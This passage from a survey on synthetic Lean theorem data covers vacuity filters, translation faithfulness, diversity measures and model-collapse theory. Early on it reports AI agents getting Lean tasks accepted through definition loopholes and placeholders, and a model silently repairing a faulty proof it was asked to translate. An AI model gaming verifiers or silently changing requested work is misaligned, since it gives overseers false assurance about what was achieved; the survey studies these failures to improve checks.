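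These flaws have probably not put many false theorems into existing datasets, since the Collatz proof relied on an unusual route into the kernel and most generators write ordinary proofs. Reinforcement learning changes the risk, because rewarding a model for every accepted proof also rewards shortcuts. Most shortcuts don't need a kernel flaw. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a group of agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a loophole in a definition, without a real proof. In another study, an audit rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, so placeholders are easy to catch. Loopholes in definitions are harder to catch because the proofs that use them are formally valid.

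### Filters for vacuous theorems

A filter for vacuity tries to derive a contradiction from a theorem's assumptions. It keeps the assumptions, replaces the conclusion with `False`, a statement that never holds, and gives the result to a prover:

```
theorem below_zero_test (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : False := by
  exact Nat.not_lt_zero n h
```

If a prover can derive a contradiction from a theorem's assumptions, the theorem is vacuous and can be thrown out. DeepSeek-Prover (2024) filtered its translated statements this way. If the prover fails, the result is inconclusive, because the assumptions may be consistent or the contradiction may be too hard to find. The opposite test is to look for an example that satisfies all the assumptions. For the assumption *n* < 10, the number 3 is enough. An example proves that the theorem is not vacuous, but for complicated assumptions both searches may fail.

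Vacuity often comes from a small mistake in translation. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) discusses a problem from China's college entrance exam about a sequence *a*₁, *a*₂, … whose first *n* terms sum to *S*ₙ. Given that 2*S*ₙ/*n* + *n* = 2*a*ₙ + 1, the student must prove that consecutive terms always differ by the same amount. A model called Kimina-Autoformalizer translated the problem into Lean but listed the conclusion among the assumptions.

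Yu and colleagues call this translation circular, but it is also vacuous. The Lean version starts its sums at *a*₀, so *S*₁ is *a*₀ and *S*₂ is *a*₀ + *a*₁. The equation then gives *a*₁ = *a*₀ for *n* = 1 and *a*₂ = *a*₀ + ½ for *n* = 2. The first two differences are therefore 0 and ½, which contradicts the added assumption that all differences are equal. A filter of the kind described above could detect this with a few lines of algebra.

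A second translation of the same problem did not assume the conclusion but still started the sums at *a*₀. Its conclusion covers the terms from *a*₁ onwards, which differ by ½ and then by ⅔, so the statement is false and no prover can prove it. Requiring a proof removes this translation from a dataset but would not remove the vacuous one.

Mutation can also produce vacuous theorems. Alchemy's `apply` method replaces an assumption with stronger conditions that may conflict with the other assumptions. Suppose a theorem assumes that *a* + *b* > *c* + *d* and *a* ≤ *c*. Replacing the first assumption with *a* > *c* and *b* > *d* makes the assumptions contradictory, although the new proof is valid.

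Even the datasets used for testing contain such errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a 2026 audit that found hundreds of defects in Lean benchmarks, including vacuous statements, missing assumptions, and variables declared as the wrong kind of number or object.

### How often translations are unfaithful

The easiest test of a translation is whether it compiles. In *IndiMathBench*, Biyani, Kirtania and colleagues (2025) had language models translate 312 problems from Indian mathematical olympiads into Lean, with up to six rounds of correction based on Lean's error messages. This produced a statement that compiled for 95.3% of the problems. Two annotators then reviewed the translations, and most needed editing. Many translations left out important details of the original problem. Some of the edits may have been stylistic, so the share that needed editing is not an error rate,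 but compiling is clearly a poor guide to whether a translation preserves the problem's meaning.

A second method is to have a language model compare the Lean statement with the original. *MathForm* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested translators on six benchmarks, allowing eight attempts per problem and counting a problem as a success if at least one attempt passed. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of problems with a translation that compiled, and the second is the percentage with one that a model also judged faithful.

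| Translator | Average of six benchmarks | Competition problems (FormalMATH-Lite) | Combinatorics (CombiBench) | Advanced algebra (FATE-X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B | 73 / 34 | 99 / 76 | 95 / 16 | 28 / 5 |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 78 / 64 | 99 / 95 | 91 / 49 | 29 / 13 |
| MathForm-8B | 88 / 72 | 100 / 95 | 93 / 47 | 54 / 37 |

All three translators do well at producing combinatorics translations that compile, but the judge accepted translations for only 16% to 49% of the problems. The gap between compiling and being accepted almost disappears for the two stronger translators on FormalMATH-Lite. An error rate measured on ordinary competition problems is therefore a poor guide to error rates in other kinds of mathematics. These figures also overstate how often a single translation is faithful, because they count a problem as a success if the judge accepts any of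 eight translations.

The judge also makes mistakes. Yu and colleagues compared three automatic methods on 488 exam problems, using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found and has a maximum of 1. Their method, LeanScorer, reached 0.92. It splits each problem into assumptions and conclusions, has a model rate the translation of each part, and gives the whole statement zero if any part has a major inconsistency. A plain model judge scored 0.07 lower than LeanScorer, and back-translation into English scored 0.27 lower. NVIDIA used back-translation together with a model judge, so its success rate of nearly 95% probably overstates the share of faithful translations.

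Training a translator against a judge can make the judge's ratings less informative. Pu and colleagues rewarded MathForm for statements that compiled and that gpt-oss-20b, a language model, rated as faithful. This stage of training raised the average share judged faithful from 66.5% to 72.4%. The gain may come partly from better translation and partly from statements that model judges tend to accept, faithful or not. Only a check by people or by proof could separate the two effects.

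If a correct Lean version of the problem already exists, a third method is to have a prover try to derive the generated statement from it, and vice versa. *ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) used this test on 244 problems, with 32 attempts at each. Its system gained 31.14% on equivalence over its starting model but only 1.64% on type checking, so a developer who looked only at whether the output passed Lean would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

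However, logical equivalence is a flawed test of whether two statements mean the same thing, because a prover that can prove both statements outright can also prove them equivalent, whatever they are about. "There are infinitely many odd numbers" implies "there are infinitely many primes", because the second statement is provable without the first. The test is informative only if the prover is too weak, or too restricted, to prove the two statements separately. Better provers will make this problem worse unless researchers limit the facts and tactics that an equivalence proof may use.

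Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, developed a version that needs no existing Lean statement. A language model reads the original and writes probes, which are short statements that should or should not follow from it. The probes are translated into Lean, and a program tests which of them follow from the candidate translation. Suppose the original says that for every integer there is a larger one, and the translation says that one integer is larger than every integer. The probe "some integer is larger than itself" exposes the error because it follows from the translation but not from the original.

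The probe-based method was tested on 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements with known errors. It detected 89.6% of the unfaithful translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. A model judge detected 63.3%, and type checking detected 41.2%. The type-checking figure is surprisingly high, since the paper defines these errors as ones that type checking can miss. The probes target four kinds of error, including dropped assumptions and quantifiers in the wrong order, so the method may do less well on others.

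Mohammad and Sheikh also give a mathematical guarantee. If each probe exposes an error with probability α, then (1/α) log(1/δ) probes are enough to catch it with probability 1 − δ. For the hardest kind of error, α is about 0.31, so 15 probes give a 99% chance of catching it. This assumes that the prover finds every proof that exists. In practice it ran out of time on about 7% of probes where a proof existed, and each probe therefore lowers the guaranteed probability by about 7 percentage points. With 15 probes the guaranteed probability falls below zero, so the evidence for the method is its measured detection rate.

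Suppose a model produces 1,000 translations, 200 of them unfaithful. At the measured rates, a model judge that catches 63.3% of the errors would leave about 73, which is at least 8% of the remaining statements. The method with probes would leave about 21, or less than 3%, but would also remove 24 faithful statements. Both filters leave an error rate far higher than that of Lean's check on proofs.

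### Whether a Lean proof vindicates the original text

Even if a formal statement is faithful, its Lean proof may not follow the argument in the original text. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that a translation that compiles therefore gives no assurance that the original proof is correct. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They asked for the argument to be written in Lean, but the model silently repaired it and returned a valid proof.

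A model that revises its output until Lean accepts it is not rewarded for preserving the original reasoning. If that reasoning is wrong, the model can succeed only by changing it.

The main example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI published a paper showing that a solution can become infinite in finite time, along with a Lean version. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5. Both proofs sum an infinite series. The Lean proof uses one whose terms shrink faster, which requires the extra derivative. This weaker bound was enough for the Lean proof because the functions involved have derivatives of every order, but it does not establish the lemma as the paper states it.

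In a second example, the Lean proof reaches a different bound on the effect of pressure by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues' point is that readers still have only the paper's own argument for the intermediate claims. They do not say that either passage in the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the final theorem to be correct.

They also argue that faithful translation is impossible to automate in general. A textbook might define *n* as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution. If the equation has a solution for every natural number, no such *n* exists and the definition is meaningless. Lean's usual function for the smallest element returns 0 in that case, so a translation can compile and support proofs about a number the textbook never defined. Deciding whether such an *n* exists is harder than the halting problem, which no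 algorithm can solve in every case.

This result is a weaker objection to translation in practice than it seems, because it covers every possible definition of this type, including ones no textbook would contain, and human translators face the same limit. A translator can also avoid the decision by adding the existence of *n* as an explicit assumption. The resulting theorem would be true whether or not such an *n* exists, though vacuous if none does. The impossibility theorem gives no estimate of how often translations of real texts go wrong.

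A failure at Meta is better evidence of the practical problem. Bastounis and colleagues report that in spring 2026 the company announced Lean translations of 26 mathematics textbooks, with 45,000 declarations. Meta said it had translated 56% of the statements in one book. Jack McCarthy examined that book and put the share translated accurately at 0%. Brian Nugent found that the proved parts of an algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in Mathlib. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mostly with other AI models. These are individual readers' comments on individual books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole collection, but they show that a large project can pass checks by AI models and still fail when an expert reads the code.

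Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, argues that Lean code is important evidence about whether a theorem is correct, but that AI-generated code needs tests first. In many cases, including the mathematics papers OpenAI released in bulk in October, nobody has yet run these tests systematically. The post rejects both the view that Lean code settles the matter and the view that readers learn little from it. It appeared after the paper by Bastounis and colleagues but is not a reply to it. Its position is compatible with their narrower claim about proofs in prose, since a reader can trust the theorem after checking the formal statement and its definitions, and still have reason to doubt the accompanying text.

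### Checks on semi-formal text

Lean can help check ordinary prose if each sentence comes with a formal counterpart. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write proofs in numbered steps, each consisting of a sentence and the Lean command that carries it out. The models did not see Lean's response, so they could not repair their mistakes. Lean then checked the commands in order. Steps before the first failure were labelled "correct", and the failing step and all later steps were labelled "incorrect". A second model tried to repair purely syntactic errors in the Lean code and, in proofs that passed, checked that the sentences matched the code.

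The team had another model review a sample blind and found that the "correct" labels were much more reliable than the "incorrect" ones. The reviewer disputed only one of 52 proofs labeled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect. A Lean command can fail for many reasons unrelated to the mathematics, such as rewriting an equation in the wrong direction, and the reviewer judged most proofs with that type of failure to be mathematically sound.

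The team therefore removed every proof whose first failure seemed to come from the formal code. This left 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labeled steps. The negative labels are still unreliable. In each of the two largest remaining categories, the reviewer judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. The reviewer was a Claude model, like the models that wrote the proofs, so it may miss some of the same errors.

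Despite this noise, the labels were useful for post-training a 4-billion-parameter model to find errors in prose proofs. On 200 held-out proofs, the model labeled every step correctly in 74.7% of cases, compared with 60.3% for the same model trained on an established set of human labels. It also did better on three of four outside benchmarks and worse on the fourth. The outside benchmarks are better evidence because the held-out set used the same labeling procedure as the training data.

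The aim of a pretraining corpus is to collect correct text, so the useful output of this method is the proofs that pass. But the method also discards many sound proofs because their Lean code fails.

### What the errors do to training data

An unfaithful translation does more harm when it is paired with the original text. If Lean has accepted a proof of the translation, the formal statement is a true theorem, even if its meaning differs from the original's. In a corpus of Lean code alone, `(3 : ℕ) - 5 = 0` correctly shows how subtraction works on Lean's natural numbers. Paired with the sentence "three minus five is zero", it teaches a model a false equation, and also a wrong translation if the model is learning to translate.

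Proofs in paired data carry the same risk. In the polynomial example, the Lean proof is valid, but pairing it with the faulty argument in a dataset makes that argument look verified. Bastounis and colleagues warn that incorrect proofs in ordinary language would harm future AI systems that train on mathematical literature. A developer could avoid this risk by keeping only the Lean proof.

This protection disappears when a statement has no proof, because a mistranslation that ends in `sorry` may be false, like the second version of the exam problem. Purely formal data can also mislead through the names it uses. In NVIDIA's example, a translation defines continuity as a property that always holds. The resulting theorems are true, but a language model that trains on them will see the word "continuous" attached to the wrong idea. Vacuous theorems do similar damage on a smaller scale, since their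 proofs show only how to exploit a contradiction and give no information about the stated conclusion.

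## Measurements of diversity and triviality in generated theorems

A program can start from *x* = *x* and derive *x* + 1 = *x* + 1, then 2(*x* + 1) = 2(*x* + 1), and so on without end. These theorems are all true and all different, so a generator could add a billion of them to a corpus without failing any check for correctness. But a language model would learn almost nothing from the second million that it hadn't learned from the first. The number of theorems in a corpus is therefore a poor measure of how much mathematics it contains.

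*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) reports a small comparison of two ways to generate theorems with a language model, testing whether each produces one particular known theorem. Over 20 runs each, one method averaged 328 theorems per run and never produced it, while the other averaged 106 and produced it in five runs. The evidence that the second method is better at finding the theorem is modest, since the reported *p*-value of 0.024 comes from a one-sided test and a two-sided test gives about 0.047. But the second method was clearly no worse, even though it generated only about a third as many theorems.

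### Measures in use

The simplest measure is the duplicate rate, the share of statements that match another exactly or overlap with it heavily. It catches copies but can miss restatements, such as *a* < *b* and *b* > *a*, which mean the same thing but look different.

Entropy is the usual measure of how theorems are spread across subjects. If subject *i* has a share *p*ᵢ of the theorems, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, and *e* to the power *H* is the effective number of subjects. Ten subjects with equal shares give 10. If one subject has 91% of the theorems and nine others have 1% each, the effective number is about 1.6. This measure doesn't account for triviality, so a corpus with one trivial identity from each subject would get the maximum score.

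Another approach is to count the distinct premises and proof steps in the proofs. Alchemy increased the number of theorems 57-fold, but this count rose by at most 30%. The measure can undervalue new theorems, since a good one may combine only familiar steps.

Embedding distance relies on a neural network that turns each statement into a vector. Two statements count as similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. The vectors may reflect wording more than mathematics. For example, the true and false Lean versions of 3 − 5 = 0 differ by a single symbol.

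Proof length and difficulty for a given prover measure depth instead of variety. Both are easy to inflate. A routine multiplication of large numbers can have a long proof, and a false statement can seem extremely difficult because the prover never finds a proof. Measured difficulty also changes whenever a better prover appears.

### LeanConjecturer's filters

Onda and colleagues use the term "triviality trap" for the tendency of generators to produce well-formed statements of no mathematical interest. LeanConjecturer has two filters against it. The first, a novelty filter, runs Lean's `exact?` command, which searches for an existing theorem that proves the statement outright. The search includes earlier conjectures, so the filter also removes repeats. The second filter runs `aesop`, a tactic that automatically tries standard proof steps, and treats a statement as trivial if `aesop` can prove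 it.

OpenAI's o3 model generated 12,289 conjectures from 40 Mathlib files, and 10,950 of them were valid Lean. Only 4,130 of those passed the novelty filter, and `aesop` failed to prove 3,776 of them. Less than a third of the original conjectures therefore remained, and most of the others were lost to repetition. The repetition came partly from prompting the model for "slight variations" on each theorem and for as many as possible. The model generated 412 conjectures from one file with a single theorem, and 108 of them were valid and could not be proved by `aesop`.

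Surviving both filters is weak evidence of value. The survivors may be false, and a statement that follows from two library theorems in two easy steps can pass as novel. The paper's list of verified theorems shows other weaknesses. It uses nearly the same argument to prove that unions of two semi-open, alpha-open or pre-open sets, which are three variants of open sets, are of the same kind. Another theorem assumes that *A* is semi-open and concludes that the interior of *A* lies inside the interior of its closure. That holds for every set *A*, so the assumption is unnecessary. A similar theorem about unions follows in one step, but its proof repeats the same three commands for more than twenty lines, so a measure based on proof length would score it highly.

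The filters also become less useful as generators improve. In *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran the same two tests on 20 candidates for major new conjectures. All 20 passed, so the tests could not rank them. Wong and colleagues describe the tests as probes and judge importance using separate scores for foundationality, novelty and potential significance.

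Onda and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a prover on 192 generated topology conjectures, later adding 121 more, though this experiment did not test the filters. Training mainly made the prover more reliable on problems it could already solve. On the original 192 conjectures, successful proofs rose from 2,285 to 5,307 out of 24,576 attempts, but the number of conjectures solved at least once rose only from 47 to 50. On 14 conjectures about alpha-open sets, the prover solved nine both before and after training.

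### Tests of diversity in fine-tuning

*QDTSynth* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) directly tested a diversity filter. The system starts from Mathlib theorems and translated problems, applies Lean tactics, and treats the intermediate goals as new statements. BERT, an older language model, turns each statement into a vector. If the vector is too similar to the center of an existing cluster, the system moves the nearest center slightly toward the vector. Otherwise, the statement starts a new cluster. After the proving stage, a second filter, which the paper calls self-assessment, uses a language model to score each theorem and its proof for redundancy, clarity and relevance, and keeps those above a threshold.

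They fine-tuned Mathstral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on Mathlib plus different versions of the synthetic data. The table shows the number of problems solved, converted from their percentages, on each 244-problem half of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems. Breadth-first search and an earlier tree search are alternative ways of generating the synthetic data.

| Training data | Validation half | Test half |
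|---|---|---|
| Mathlib alone | 78 | 78 |
| Mathlib + full QDTSynth | 92 | 90 |
| – without diversity screening | 89 | 87 |
| – without self-assessment | 84 | 85 |
| Mathlib + breadth-first search | 78 | 76 |
| – with both filters added | 80 | 80 |
| Mathlib + earlier tree search | 80 | 81 |
| – with both filters added | 87 | 86 |

Diversity screening led to three more solved problems in each half, a gain so small that it might disappear in a repeated run. Self-assessment led to eight more in the first half and five more in the second. The filters also helped with both rival generators, so their combined effect is less likely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues don't give the sizes of the datasets, so it is unclear how much data each filter removed.

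They conclude from the breadth-first results that more data can be counterproductive if its quality is low. Their results for other models don't support this as a general rule. The same kind of data raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 23.36% to 29.51% on the test half.

In *StepFun-Formalizer*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), a different team from Alchemy's, sought variety by adding a second translator. They translated about 256,000 competition problems into Lean, ran an existing prover on the results, and removed duplicates. They then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the proofs that Lean accepted. Of the three datasets, one used a single translation of each problem by Kimina-Autoformalizer, another used two by the same model, and the third used one by Kimina and one by their own StepFun-Formalizer.

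| Source of statements | Proofs after removing duplicates | FormalMATH-Lite, 32 attempts | CombiBench, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina, once | 89,473 | 44.9% | 2% |
| Kimina, twice | 112,121 | 45.4% | 3% |
| Kimina and StepFun | 120,602 | 46.4% | 4% |

The two-translator dataset was the largest and produced the best scores. It beat two rounds of Kimina by about four problems out of 425 on FormalMATH-Lite and one out of 100 on CombiBench. With a single attempt per problem, the two datasets tied at 32.5% on FormalMATH-Lite.

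The dataset may be larger because the prover succeeds more often on StepFun's statements, rather than because the statements are more varied. In a separate test on 10,000 problems, the prover succeeded on 4,940 of StepFun's statements, about 9% more than the 4,549 of Kimina's. At that ratio, a StepFun translation of the full collection would yield about 7,700 more proofs than a second Kimina translation, which is most of the actual difference of 8,481. The experiment shows that a second translator is useful, but a better translator with the same style as Kimina might have been nearly as useful.

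The same team also tested a filter for triviality, this time on the training data for a translator. A language model removed statements that it judged tautological, contradictory, irrelevant or trivial, which cut the data by 28%, from 253,913 statements to 182,548. Removing them barely changed the share of correct translations at the first attempt, which went from 25.4% to 25.1% on one benchmark and from 4.9% to 5.2% on another.

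### Self-play as a walk on a graph

In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) define diversity mathematically. They treat theorems as points in a graph and link two theorems only if every prover of a given type has a similar chance of proving both. The conjecturer moves from a known theorem to a random neighbor. If the current prover has a reasonable chance of proving that neighbor, it becomes training data for the next prover.

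Their first result concerns the number of theorems the prover can prove. It rests on five assumptions:

- The process starts with a supply of theorems whose proofs are known.
- Training on a set of proved theorems produces a prover that succeeds, with probability at least *p* per attempt, on all but a share ε of similar theorems.
- The success rates of any prover on two linked theorems differ by at most *p*/2.
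- The conjecturer can list all the neighbors of any theorem.
- The graph is infinite and well connected: for any finite set of theorems, at least a share 1/κ of its members' links lead out of the set.

Under these assumptions, and if ε is below 1/(2κ²), a lower bound on the number of provable theorems grows in each round by a factor of

```
((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²
```

With κ = 3 and ε = 0.01, the factor is about 1.10, so the bound doubles roughly every seven rounds. The guarantee holds with high probability, but the probability of failure can add up over the rounds.

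The theorem does not show that the growth is worthwhile. Suppose each identity *t* = *t* leads to two new ones, *t* + 1 = *t* + 1 and 2*t* = 2*t*. The resulting tree satisfies the connectivity condition with κ = 3, and any competent prover can prove every identity in it. A corpus can therefore grow exponentially while containing only trivial theorems. Chen and Li acknowledge this problem and give increasingly complex arithmetic as their example.

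Their remedy is to count the theorems within a few steps, τ, of something the prover can already prove. To encourage a large count, they score the training data by taking a random theorem from it, walking τ random steps and recording where the walk ends:

```
diversity = 1 / Σ (probability of ending at z)² / π(z)
```

The sum runs over all theorems *z*, and π(*z*) is the share of time a very long walk spends at *z*. Suppose the graph consists of two equal clusters with hardly any links between them, and the position reached by a short walk doesn't depend on where in its cluster it began. A set of six training theorems from one cluster then scores ½, while a set with three from each cluster scores 1, the maximum. Chen and Li prove that a high score guarantees a large number of theorems within reach.

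The improved conjecturer uses a related quantity called diffusion similarity, which is high for two theorems if short random walks from them tend to end in the same places. When choosing where to go next, the conjecturer gives more weight to neighbors that are unlike the others, which often lead to another cluster.

Chen and Li prove an advantage only for a very regular kind of graph, made of clusters of *M* theorems. All theorems in a cluster are linked to one another, and each also has one link to each of *r* other clusters. With *M* = 1,000 and *r* = 4, an ordinary random walk leaves its cluster in about 0.4% of steps, while the improved conjecturer leaves in about 80%. They bound how long each method needs to spread out, and the bound for the improved method is smaller by a factor of order *M*/*r*². Chen and Li believe these bounds are tight, but they have not proved that the ordinary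 walk needs that long, and they have no guarantee for less regular clusters.

The assumptions about links are the hardest to meet in practice. A conjecturer that edits Lean statements will often produce false ones, and a small edit can greatly change a statement's difficulty. Computing diffusion similarity exactly requires exploring the graph around each theorem. Chen and Li prove that a neural network could learn this similarity from examples of nearby and unrelated theorems, provided that the network can represent the ideal solution and training finds it.

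Even a perfect implementation of the framework would not detect triviality. In a well-connected graph, such as the tree of identities, any large set of theorems counts as diverse. The framework can spread a prover's effort across clusters, but another method has to determine which clusters are worth exploring.

### Whether interest can be measured

The best evidence that interest can be measured comes from the theorems mathematicians single out. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) uses three signs of interest in Mathlib: whether a file's documentation lists a theorem among its main results, whether the theorem appears on a curated list, and whether it has a name. A simple weighted score predicted all three from features available as soon as a theorem is proved. Given a main result and an unlisted theorem from the same subject, the score ranked the main result higher 78% of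 the time. For curated lists and named theorems, it was 83%.

The score is higher for theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, rest on a deep chain of earlier results and draw on several subjects. No single feature did as well as the combination. The ratio of proof length to statement length, which some generators use alone, reached only 67% to 69%. The score did about as well as a language-model judge that was given the proof, except on curated lists, where the judge did better. Weights fitted on Mathlib also predicted which theorems in Metamath's main library were on a list of 100 famous theorems almost as well as weights fitted on that library.

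These results are about theorems that people chose to write. A filter for generated theorems often has to choose among close variants, and the score fails at this. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 notable theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions. With the obvious trivialities removed, the score identified the original 62% of the time, against 26% for a random choice. But most of this success came from the text before the theorem in its file, which the theorem's author wrote to lead up to it. Without that text, the score was right 33% of the time, against 21% for chance, and even this small advantage disappeared on types of variant that were not in its training data. Mutation systems such as Alchemy produce these kinds of variant.

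Interest scores can also be learned by trial and error. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a program that starts from a few concepts and constructs definitions and conjectures. A score determines which concepts it develops further, and a language model repeatedly rewrites the score to improve it. They counted how many items the program rediscovered from a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems in elementary number theory. Starting from basic arithmetic, the program found 4.4 items per run with random choices, 8.6 with the best hand-written score, and an average of 24.0 with the best learned scores.

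This is good evidence that a learned score can direct a search toward known mathematics, but weaker evidence about new mathematics, because the program was rewarded for finding what people had already found. The learned scores also rated equality far too highly, and the program produced too many redundant or vacuous statements.

Interest therefore seems measurable enough to separate a major theorem from a routine lemma, but no current score is reliable for choosing among thousands of variants of the same lemma. Using a score as a training target would also be risky because a generator could raise the ratio of proof length to statement length by padding its proofs.

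### Measures that predict a better model

Having a language model judge quality has worked best so far. Self-assessment had the largest effect of any single filter in Wang and colleagues' experiments. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a model called the Guide scores each generated problem for clarity and for relevance to an unsolved problem, and marks down messy or overly complex ones. The paper lists this quality reward among the changes that keep self-play from collapsing during long runs.

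The evidence for embedding distance is weaker, with a gain of three problems on each half of miniF2F. The gain from a second translator is also small and hard to separate from the effects of a larger dataset and a better translator. LeanConjecturer's two filters save computing time, but Onda and colleagues did not compare training with and without them. There is also no such comparison for the interest scores of Gangloff and of Tsoukalas and colleagues, which predict human choices or rediscoveries, or for Chen and Li's diversity measure, which has only theoretical support. Spread over subjects, variety of premises and proof length may all be useful for describing a corpus, but none of these studies isolates their effect on a trained model.

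All the training evidence comes from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, mostly on competition problems, so variety and triviality may matter more or less in pretraining. To find out, researchers would need to pretrain the same model separately on several equal-sized samples from one generator, with the samples differing on only one measure.

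## Theory: what has been proved about training on model output

Repeated training on model output can make models steadily worse. Mathematical results show that this depends on whether the older data is kept and whether the output is filtered. Most of the proofs concern models far simpler than a language model, such as straight-line fits to noisy data, so they are more useful for understanding mechanisms than for predicting the size of effects in practice. For machine-generated theorems, they suggest that a corpus can lose variety even when a proof checker keeps it correct.

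### Competing definitions of model collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. In three, collapse means that a model's error on real data rises at all, rises catastrophically, or grows without limit from round to round. In four others, it means that the variety of the model's output shrinks toward zero, that rare items vanish, that distinct groups disappear or blur together, or that the model starts producing things real data would never contain. In the last, it means that error no longer falls with the size of the training set in the usual way.

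The same result can count as collapse under one definition and not under another. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a team that trained an image generator on synthetic data and saw its error double by the fifth round and then level off. The team called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, took the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising.

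*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds a definition of collapse for a single chain of models. A chain collapses if, after enough rounds, it is almost certain to be at least some fixed distance from the truth, even with very large samples. The argument for this definition is that a developer can afford to train only one chain of large models, so the average over many chains is of little use.

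### How rare items and variety disappear

Suppose one theorem in a thousand uses a certain technique, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 theorems. The probability that none of them uses the technique is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, and the next model trains only on these theorems and reproduces the frequencies in them, the technique is permanently lost. With 10,000 theorems, the probability of losing it falls to about 0.005%. A real language model may rediscover the technique by combining others, which this calculation ignores.

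If the process continues long enough, the corpus will contain only copies of a single item. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the expected number of rounds this takes is proportional to the number of samples per round. For a corpus the size of the public web, it would take trillions of models. Total collapse is therefore not a practical threat in this simple setting, but the rarest items start to disappear in the first round.

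Variety can also shrink gradually. Suppose a model consists of a bell curve, fitted to 100 numbers by maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the curve that makes the observed numbers most probable. This method measures spread around the average of the sample. That average is always at least as close to the sample as the true average is, so the method underestimates the true variance by a factor of 99/100 on average. If each new curve is fitted to 100 numbers drawn from the previous one, the losses multiply:

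```
average variance after t rounds = (1 − 1/100)^t × original variance
```

After 100 rounds, the average variance is about 37% of the original. Most chains fall below this average because a few with unusually high variance raise it. The median chain's variance is about 13% of the original.

A standard correction to the formula removes the bias, so the average variance stays at 100% of the original. But the variance of the median chain still falls to about 36% after 100 rounds. The center of the curve also moves by a random amount each round, and after 100 rounds its expected squared distance from the starting point equals the original variance. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that an influential proof of collapse depends on this drift, which makes the expected error grow without limit. Readers might easily attribute that growth to the loss of rare items instead.

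### Replacement and accumulation

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacement, in which each model trains only on the newest synthetic data, with accumulation, in which it trains on all earlier data plus the new. They used linear regression, where each answer is a weighted sum of *d* inputs plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from *T* real examples. It then generates new answers to the same questions, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from them. The expected error after *n* rounds is:

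```
replacement:    σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n
accumulation:   σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)
```

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error under accumulation is at most about 1.64 times the first model's error. The sum stays bounded because the data from round *i* make up only a share 1/*i* of the training set when they are added. Their noise shifts the estimate in proportion to that share, and squaring the shift gives the 1/*i*² term in the sum.

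Accumulation also gives later models more data, but more data alone doesn't keep the error bounded. If each model trains only on its predecessor's output, the error still grows without limit, though slowly, even when that output grows to match the size of the accumulated dataset. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Training data | 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
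|---|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic data, fixed size | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Newest synthetic data, growing size | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All earlier data plus the new | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

To stop the growth with synthetic data alone, the sample has to grow faster than in the middle row. Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) report in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* that earlier work proved the sample size must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds, which soon becomes impractical.

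These results depend on the strong assumptions that the true relationship is linear, the noise averages to zero, and the original data stay in the training set. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bound beyond linear regression. But theorem generators also have systematic faults, such as favoring a few topics, and these do not average out over many samples as noise does.

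A bounded error also doesn't show that training on model output helps. In the regression model, every round adds noise and no new knowledge, so it is best to stop after the first round. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can be worse than one trained only on real data.

Other theorems concern how much real data a chain needs. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses a simple statistical model of language and proves that training only on synthetic data always leads to collapse. When real data is included, the outcome depends on the amount of synthetic data. *A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a constant share of real data is enough for convergence in a simplified analysis of transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

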